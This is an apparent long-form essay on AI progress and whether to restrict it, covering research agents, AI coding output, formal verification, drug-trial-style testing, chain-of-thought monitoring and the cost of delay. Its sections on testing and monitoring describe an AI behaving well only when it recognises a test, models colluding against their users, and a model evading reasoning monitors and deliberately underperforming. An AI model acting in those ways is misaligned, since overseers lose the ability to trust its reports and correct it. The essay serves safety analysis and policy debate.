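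METR measured progress on *well-specified* tasks, and people probably do most of the specifying, according to Hyperdimensional. The blog defines weak recursion as a technology helping people make better versions of it, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. Strong recursion would mean that AI plans and builds its successor on its own, and the blog reports almost no evidence of that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote in an essay of 30 November that today's AI can't do this but may be able to in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

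Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on the part of research that has no automatic score. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed what the agent wrote.

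The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with less than half of the model budget spent. They asked other AI tools to review their drafts dozens of times. None of those reviews recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

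Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, which suggests that they weren't specific to one model. But both models are older than those of late autumn, and the record of predictions about mathematics is a reason not to assume that the failures will last.

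Even full automation might not lead to runaway progress. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose, for example, that an improvement worth 100 units helps AI find another 10 to 20, which help it find another 1 to 4, and so on. The total then levels off at about 111 to 125. Naam says he could be wrong and calls for better data, and his estimate predates the METR study of October's progress.

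### From more code to more products

AI should have its biggest engineering advantage in software, because computers can run and test it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool, ranging from tools that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

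| What the researchers counted | After adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks towards the bottom of the table because each stage also needs people, who review changes and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that human work and the code that AI produces are poor substitutes for each other, with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25. If both matter equally and you set each to 1 at the start, this corresponds to

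output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by 26%. But if AI takes over the human work as well, the limit disappears. How long the bottleneck lasts therefore depends on whether AI learns to review and decide.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

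In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this pattern across the economy. They distinguish inventing a method from developing and adopting products that use it. Electricity took decades to raise productivity much because factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and work to use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

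This argument concerns how quickly designs come into use, so the autumn's mathematical results hardly affect it, since a mathematician can use a new theorem without a licence, a factory or a customer. If hospitals and power companies began to adopt AI designs within months, that would count against the argument. But AI could become better than engineers at design long before its designs come into use. Narayanan and Kapoor also worked on the study that found AI agents fell short in open-ended research, which is better evidence on whether AI can replace researchers than the slow spread of AI products.

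Evidence from the laboratory sciences is harder to interpret. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something important, but the case doesn't show that AI makes discoveries in biology without people who already know where to look.

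### Would engineers understand the designs?

Even if AI does outrun engineers in some field, they may still be able to follow its designs, contrary to the third claim, because a system's skill at design doesn't determine how hard its designs are to understand. A simple program produced Thompson's baffling circuit, whereas engineers could read the scheduling rule written by the far more capable AlphaEvolve.

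A design is often hard to follow because nothing limited how its parts could affect each other, as with Thompson's circuit. Language models learn from human text and code, so they tend to use concepts people already have. Developers can also ask them for a design with separate, documented parts, although this might reduce performance somewhat.

Engineers may not try to understand the designs that AI produces. When they have a fast and reliable test, they can use a design without knowing why it works, and a company that waits for an explanation may lose to a competitor that doesn't. AI is most likely to outrun engineers in fields with such tests, where people also have the least immediate need to understand its work.

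## Is it dangerous to rely on what nobody understands?

Relying on something nobody understands is often safe if people have another way to check whether it works and can survive being wrong. A machine-checked proof can provide that check for a theorem, and a series of tests can provide it for an antenna or a drug. Both methods are much less useful for judging proposals from an AI system that might be trying to mislead the people checking them.

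### The argument from uncheckable proposals

Suppose an AI system more capable than any engineer proposes a new way to run a country's power grid. The argument for restricting such systems goes like this:

1. People can reject a harmful proposal only if they can evaluate it.
2. The most useful proposals of a sufficiently capable system will be ones that people can't evaluate.
3. So anyone who acts on those proposals is trusting the system.
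4. Nobody knows how to make such a system trustworthy.

All four claims appear in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of dangers by Yudkowsky, who works at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He supports the second claim by pointing out that people would use such a system because it knows things they don't. If they could work out every effect of its plan in advance, he argues, the system would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. The plan also takes effect in a world that nobody fully understands, so reading the plan can't reveal all its consequences.

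*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that if people asked AI how to make AI safe, they couldn't tell which of the proposed solutions were right. Some people who build AI have similar worries. In Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*, Alexandr Wang describes the Riemann proof as completed with the help of "an alien mind that we don’t understand". He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control alongside systems a thousand times smarter than they are.

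If people act on a proposal before they understand it, the risk is the same whether they could understand it eventually or never, so the argument doesn't require anything to be beyond human understanding in principle. People's usual shortcuts for judging a proposal may also fail. Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing terribly and emphasising the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal".

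### Checking can be easier than finding

The second claim is too strong. Many people who could never have found the Jacobian counterexample can check it with school algebra, and Lean's kernel accepted the Riemann proof before anyone could explain it.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to use this difference to control AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they explain that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, while the time needed to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length. The checker for a system called Metamath has just 300 lines of code. However intelligent an AI is, it can't get a false theorem past a correct checker.

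It matters that the checker is an ordinary program. When Sumner had AI translate Bun, he relied partly on other copies of Claude to review each change. If two reviewers each miss one flaw in a hundred, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in ten thousand. But copies of the same model probably miss many of the same flaws. MIRI also raises the possibility that two very advanced systems could make a deal at the expense of the people relying on them. A proof checker has no goals, so it can't make such a deal.

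However, people can use a proof checker only after somebody has stated exactly what to check. "This bridge never carries more than 400 tonnes" is precise enough, but Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about claims like "This plan will turn out well", which are too vague.

### A bridge with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that people should accept powerful AI only as code that comes with a proof of its safety. AI could write the code and the proof, but people would decide what requirements the code must meet, and AI would not write the program that checks the proof. Computer chips, drones and DNA-synthesis machines would not run anything without a valid proof. They compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rule.

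In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example. His team took a network that had learned to add, automatically extracted its method as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the network's training data.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety guarantee for an AI system into three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

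Take an old bridge that can safely carry 400 tonnes, with a barrier at each end. An AI-written program decides when to let the next vehicle on. The world model assumes that no vehicle weighs more than 40 tonnes and that sensors count every vehicle on and off. The specification is that the load never exceeds 400 tonnes. The proof has three steps:

1. The bridge starts empty.
2. The program lets vehicles on one at a time, and only when there are nine or fewer on the bridge, so there are never more than ten.
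3. Ten vehicles of at most 40 tonnes weigh at most 400 tonnes.

This covers every possible sequence of traffic, which no amount of testing could do. Even if the program uses a million unreadable lines to predict queues, the guarantee holds as long as the checker confirms step 2. An engineer needs to understand only the model and the specification, which together are only a few lines long.

If nine 40-tonne lorries are on the bridge and a 70-tonne crane follows them, the load is 430 tonnes, even though the proof contains no mistake. The bridge could also be overloaded if a sensor missed a lorry, or if rust reduced what it can safely carry to 350 tonnes while the program still correctly enforced the old limit.

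Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including this uncertainty in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a valid proof will meet its specification for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose one vehicle in a million breaks an assumption of the model and 1,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day. The guaranteed minimum probability is then 69% over one year but only 2.6% over ten. The bridge may survive a broken assumption, especially if engineers leave a safety margin, but somebody has to keep comparing the model with the real bridge.

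That matters more when a powerful search produces the design, because a search can find gaps in the model that ordinary use would rarely expose. Thompson's evolved circuit relied on effects in the silicon that its wiring diagram left out, so a proof based on the diagram would not have applied to the circuit that worked.

### How much of the world can a proof cover?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal proofs do not give nearly enough assurance that AI is safe. Proofs apply to symbols, he says, and nobody has a sufficiently accurate symbolic model of the situations in which AI is most dangerous.

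One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in software for the landing. The verification did not cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. He cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would reduce 50 failures in 100 missions to 40.

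Biology is much harder to model. Dickson thinks you would have to simulate a new virus in a human body for years to prove that it is harmless. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. You would also need to know the body's starting state. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 million gigabytes.

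Even if a proof about a DNA-synthesis machine is correct, the buyer has to check that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. A user can't do this for a chatbot running on a company's servers.

A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he was attacking a stronger proposal than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. They suggest machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, and a machine can check each order against a list of forbidden sequences without a simulated human body. That seems right, and such a machine would be worth having. But it wouldn't stop a new pathogen that isn't on the list, and a more capable AI would be better at designing one.

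*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier warning from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a safety proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that known physics is accurate enough under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. This is a good answer for a bridge, but they admit that you can't tell from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

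Tegmark and Omohundro think that people have no safe alternative to proving a system safe. They argue that a computer has only finitely many states, so if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it misbehave, and a hostile superintelligence may find it. But failing to find a proof doesn't show that the computer can be made to misbehave, because the shortest proof may be too long to write down.

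Progress since 2024 has been very uneven. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro could point to a program that proved 82.6% of the theorems in the Metamath library. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude produced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so finding proofs is now much less of an obstacle. But Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, and his main objections concern models and specifications. In November 2026, Hindustan Times noted that medicine and materials science still have nothing comparable to Lean.

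Software is the most promising area, because programmers can describe a program's behaviour much more exactly than a doctor can describe a patient's. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI translate code from one language to another and prove that the two versions do the same thing. Sumner relied on tests for Bun, and they missed 19 faults. A proof of equivalence could have caught Rust's deletion of a check, but only if its model of Rust included the version that users receive.

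In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several approaches to safety, but thinks many papers claim far too much for it.

### What a test shows without an explanation

Societies already rely on things that nobody can fully explain, such as anaesthetics, because people have tested them. A clinical trial can show that a drug works even if its mechanism is unknown.

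Suppose doctors toss a coin for each of 2,000 patients to decide who gets a new drug, and 1,000 end up in each group. Of the patients who don't get the drug, 100 die, compared with 60 of those who do. Apart from the drug, the groups differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If the drug did nothing, a difference in deaths this large would turn up in only about one trial in a thousand. The doctors therefore have strong evidence that the drug saves lives.

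They have learned this about patients like those in the trial, who take the same dose for the same length of time. They have learned very little about rare harms. If the drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that it killed none of the 1,000 people who took it in the trial. If ten million people later take it, it will kill about 1,000 of them. The doctors would have had to give the drug to about 30,000 patients beforehand to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such death.

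The same is true of machines. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of passing that test. They also say the result may not last, because human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, making road conditions different from those in the test.

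An explanation helps people predict which changes matter. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers also got better materials, so theory probably doesn't account for the whole improvement. But someone who knows why a bridge stands can judge whether a heavier lorry or a longer span is safe without waiting for a collapse.

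People also need to survive the failures that testing reveals. If a drug trial goes badly, it harms some of the patients and the doctors stop it. Yudkowsky mainly fears a system powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from that failure. If you doubt that any AI could do so much damage, you can treat an AI's proposals much like new drugs. If you think one could, a good record in smaller tests is much less reassuring, since the dangerous behaviour may appear only once the system is powerful enough to succeed.

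### When a system can recognise a test

A drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but software can behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test conditions and reduced pollution only then. Dalrymple and colleagues worry that an AI system could likewise learn to tell tests from real use and behave well only in tests. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because such a system would pass those too.

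Something an AI designs usually can't do this. An antenna, for example, can't detect that an engineer is measuring it. But a designer trying to make the antenna fail could give it a weakness that the planned tests would miss. Engineers can reduce this risk by waiting until the design is final to choose some of the tests, and by having people who had no part in the design choose them.

The risk also depends on what kind of AI produced the design. Urania, the program that designed gravitational-wave detectors, is a *narrow system*, an AI system built for one task. It had no information about the people who might build its designs and could not plan to deceive them. A *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, has a great deal of information about people and how they test AI. Tests are therefore a better substitute for an explanation when a narrow system produced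 the design.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can also search a frontier model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, for signs of deception and other misconduct. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that in mid-2025 Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this method valuable but "fragile".

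On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, including in tests where it deliberately performed below its ability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the model card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

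These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to, not what it does by default. OpenAI found no evidence that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and says it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on the model's reasoning, there may be fewer flags partly because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

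Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, which passes its internal signals through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more of its work in numbers that people can't read instead of in text. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

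A readable chain of thought isn't always an accurate account of what a model did. Anthropic's model, for example, misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59. But a developer who reads a plan to cheat in one learns something that a passed test would not have revealed. OpenAI concludes that developers also need other ways to audit a model's alignment.

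## What discoveries would restricting AI give up?

A temporary restriction on AI would delay discoveries but permanently prevent few of them. The delay would have little practical effect in mathematics. It could lead to millions of deaths by slowing medicine, but only if AI speeds up biology as much as it has sped up mathematics, which nobody has shown. Whether a restriction is worth the delay depends mainly on how much it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

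### Delayed or lost

If governments had halted AI development in 2025, somebody would probably still have found the Jacobian counterexample eventually, but mathematicians would have gone without its benefits until then. That loss is the *delay cost*.

Restricting AI would permanently prevent a discovery only if people could never make it without AI, either because it is out of reach in practice or because it is beyond them in principle. Fewer discoveries are out of reach in practice than it might seem, because ordinary software can find some proofs too long for anyone to read, as it did for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. Nobody has identified a useful discovery that only a frontier model could make, though such a discovery would be hard to name in advance.

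The restriction also has to be permanent. A two-year pause delays even a discovery that only AI can make by about two years.

However, delaying a cure means losing it for patients who die in the meantime. A proof found in 2035 instead of 2026 is still nearly as useful to mathematicians, but a cure delayed that long can't help a patient who died in 2030.

### How long would the Riemann hypothesis have waited?

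As a rough measure, the proof came 9 to 24 years before the forecast dates of about 2035 on Metaculus and perhaps 2050 from Tao.

Neither forecast assumed a world without AI. Understanding AI reports that Tao was speculating about an AI-assisted proof. The Metaculus forecasters also knew what AI could do. According to Zvi, as recently as July they had expected a proof in the 2040s. The summer's AI results are the most likely reason they moved the date forward. Without any AI, the wait could have been much longer than 24 years, since the problem had already gone unsolved for 167.

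The delay could also have been shorter. Zvi points out that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035. And if Masullo can repair the draft he wrote without AI, people might have had a proof within a few years anyway. A delay of 9 to 24 years is a reasonable guess, but the true figure could be well outside that range.

People were closer to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL, told NPR that everyone agreed it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were also using AI, were already nearing a solution when OpenAI started its agents. OpenAI's run may therefore have brought the result forward by only months, though AI as a whole may have brought it forward by years.

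Neither delay would have mattered much outside mathematics. Most mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and had already worked out many of its consequences. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations every day without waiting for proofs about them. Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper insight into the equations would probably provide "a new toolkit to understand complicated solutions to fluids", which could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft wings. That benefit would come some time after the proof, because it depends on people understanding the proof.

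### Amodei's forecast for medicine

The argument that we would lose a great deal by delaying AI rests mostly on medicine. In its best-known version, the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct laboratory experiments. He expects such AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

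His reasoning starts from the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks more talent would produce them at least ten times as fast, for three reasons:

- The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.
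- Successful projects often began as small side projects, so money was not the main obstacle.

Amodei lists five factors that limit how much intelligence can speed up progress: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. For example, cells can only grow so fast, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Because of these limits, he doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year.

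The forecast depends heavily on how well the rest of biology keeps up. If major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at today's pace, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of Amodei's range. The gain could be much smaller if the other work is a bottleneck, as review is for AI-written code.

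Clinical trials are the most obvious bottleneck. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because doctors need large trials to detect small effects. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. His point is fair when the aim is to show that a very effective drug works, but doctors would still need to treat tens of thousands of people to find rare harms, and a drug against ageing might take decades to show its full effect. Amodei hopes that researchers will find measurable signs of ageing that let them test such drugs sooner.

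He also predicts that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, noting that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, 50 years of progress would cut them by 64% and 100 years by 87%. A 95% cut would take nearly 150 years, so he is assuming that AI would do more than speed up the present trend. His forecast that people will live to 150 is bolder. He acknowledges that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century mostly because fewer children died.

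Amodei calls all this guesswork, and he runs a company that sells AI. By late 2026, AI could prove unsolved theorems, which is one part of his definition. But nobody had shown that it could run a biology research programme at close to the speed he describes.

Even if he is right, a pause would delay discoveries by a limited amount. Suppose AI makes biology progress ten times as fast, and a particular cure is 50 years of ordinary progress away. If AI starts now, the cure arrives in five years. If AI starts two years late, people make two years of progress by themselves and AI covers the other 48 in 4.8 years, so the cure arrives after 6.8 years. The pause delays the cure by 1.8 years, while a permanent ban would delay it by 45 years.

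### Surgery or safety first?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but will die without the operation. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, developing it raises life expectancy whenever

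(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, although the toss leaves their life expectancy unchanged. An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses, so by the same arithmetic it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain if the other 3% each got 1,400 years of life.

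The model also leaves out the option of waiting, which Bostrom adds next. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Rearranged, his formula says to wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r measures how fast the risk falls. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. Starting from a risk of 20%, people should wait about eight months. Starting from 50%, they should wait a little over nine years.

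However, a death rate of 1/40 would mean that 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, when the true number is about 62 million. Bostrom's figure gives the right average lifespan, but it assumes people are equally likely to die at any age, which exaggerates how many die during a short delay. With today's death rate of about 0.76%, the threshold drops to about 6%, and the best wait starting from a risk of 20% is about eleven years instead of eight months. In practice, the wait would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. The case for launching quickly is therefore much weaker than this version of the model suggests.

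In later versions, Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a pause could push work into secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, making progress more abrupt when it ended. The pause might also never end, and the delayed benefits would then be lost permanently.

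In a foreword to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and stresses that he left out other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

The largest omission is future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued there that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. If a good future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million years of that future, so a delay of a few decades hardly matters.

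The two papers are compatible because they answer different questions. Someone who cares only about people alive today has a strong reason to worry about delay, but someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live should put safety far ahead of speed, provided that waiting makes people safer.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much danger people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his first model, using advanced AI makes consumption grow at a yearly rate g but carries a yearly risk δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

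Using AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives put at risk. People should therefore stop when

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is now about 6.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Then g/δ is 10, and people should use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists also use γ to measure risk aversion.

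1. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln c, where c is 1 today. For this to reach 10, ln c must reach 4, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% a year, with a total extinction risk of about one in three.
2. If γ is 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth makes life at most a sixth better. The value of a year of life is now 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is about 1.57. That takes 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%.

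At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people shouldn't use AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how the model works.

In his second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start but may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

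| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, because a tenth car is worth much less to you than the first. Halving the death rate raises it a lot, because Jones counts each extra year of life in full. In a simple case with no discounting of the future, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

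The argument against restricting AI is much stronger if AI will lengthen lives than if it will only make people richer, so Amodei's forecast for biology matters far more here than any forecast of economic growth.

Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution in this model either. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same. If AI halves death rates, the lower discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation also lives longer.

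That result seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because Jones compares AI now with no AI ever. If people could wait, make AI safer and then get the same long lives, they would do better than with either option. He says delay may be best while safety research is still reducing the risk. Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds pauses, and an August 2025 correction to it showed that a pause was the best choice for some settings.

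Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Many would consider extinction worse, because it also prevents everything later generations might have done, so they should accept less risk than the table allows.

### A break-even calculation

You can compare a delay with a reduction in risk by counting lives, which doesn't require a theory of wellbeing. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent 10% of those deaths, or 6 million a year, a restriction that delays this by two years would lead to 12 million more deaths.

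If everyone died, that would be 8.2 billion deaths. Cutting the chance of this by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average, so the two-year delay breaks even if it cuts the chance by

12 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.15 percentage points.

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Length of delay | Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
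|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1% | 1.2 million | 0.015 points |
| 2 years | 10% | 12 million | 0.15 points |
| 2 years | 50% | 60 million | 0.73 points |
| 2 years | 100% | 120 million | 1.5 points |
| 10 years | 10% | 60 million | 0.73 points |
| 10 years | 50% | 300 million | 3.7 points |

Whether a pause would achieve such a cut depends on how high the risk is and how quickly safety research reduces it. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, two years bring it down to 16.2%, a cut of 3.8 percentage points. That is about 26 times the cut needed to justify a two-year delay if AI would prevent 10% of deaths. If the risk starts at 1% and falls at the same rate, the cut is 0.19 points, which is still just enough.

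Even someone who puts the risk at 1% could therefore support a two-year pause, as long as they expect it to work. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should still oppose a pause that would only move the same research to a less careful country, because the delay would lead to 12 million deaths without making anyone safer. On these numbers, people who disagree about a short pause should focus more on whether it would reduce the danger than on how dangerous AI is.

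Counting years of life instead of lives makes delay look less harmful. Suppose the people AI would save are mostly old or ill and would gain ten years each, while the average person has 40 years left. The break-even cut then falls from 0.15 to about 0.04 points. This changes if AI ends ageing, because the people it saves could live for centuries too.

The calculation leaves out future generations. Counting them would make a cut in extinction risk worth far more. It also leaves out the suffering and poverty that AI might relieve without preventing deaths, the protection it might offer against other dangers, such as engineered diseases, and the AI disasters that would kill some people but not everyone. Finally, it assumes that a restriction stops all the medical benefits, though narrow systems might still provide some of them.

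### What past restrictions delayed

Biologists have paused work on a promising technology before. In 1974 a group of scientists called for a temporary halt to two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind would insert genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying pieces of DNA. The other would join such pieces to DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

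The scientists met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) marked the meeting's fiftieth anniversary in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. At the meeting, the scientists partly lifted the halt and agreed that laboratories should match their safety measures to each experiment's estimated risk, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* recounts. By the early 1980s, researchers and new biotechnology companies were racing to clone genes, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

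A pause of about a year didn't ruin the field. It is harder to say what it delayed, because no similar group of biologists carried on as before. The pause was narrow and voluntary, and the scientists planned from the start to replace it with something better. Paul Berg's group at Stanford had adopted an earlier moratorium of its own in 1971, but rapid breakthroughs in the field soon overtook it.

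Researchers have measured how a funding restriction affected American stem-cell research. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them usually means destroying an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed, though researchers could still create new lines with private money. The policy opened the first federal funding for this research, although some later accounts, including one by the think tank ITIF (2012), describe it as a ban on federal funding.

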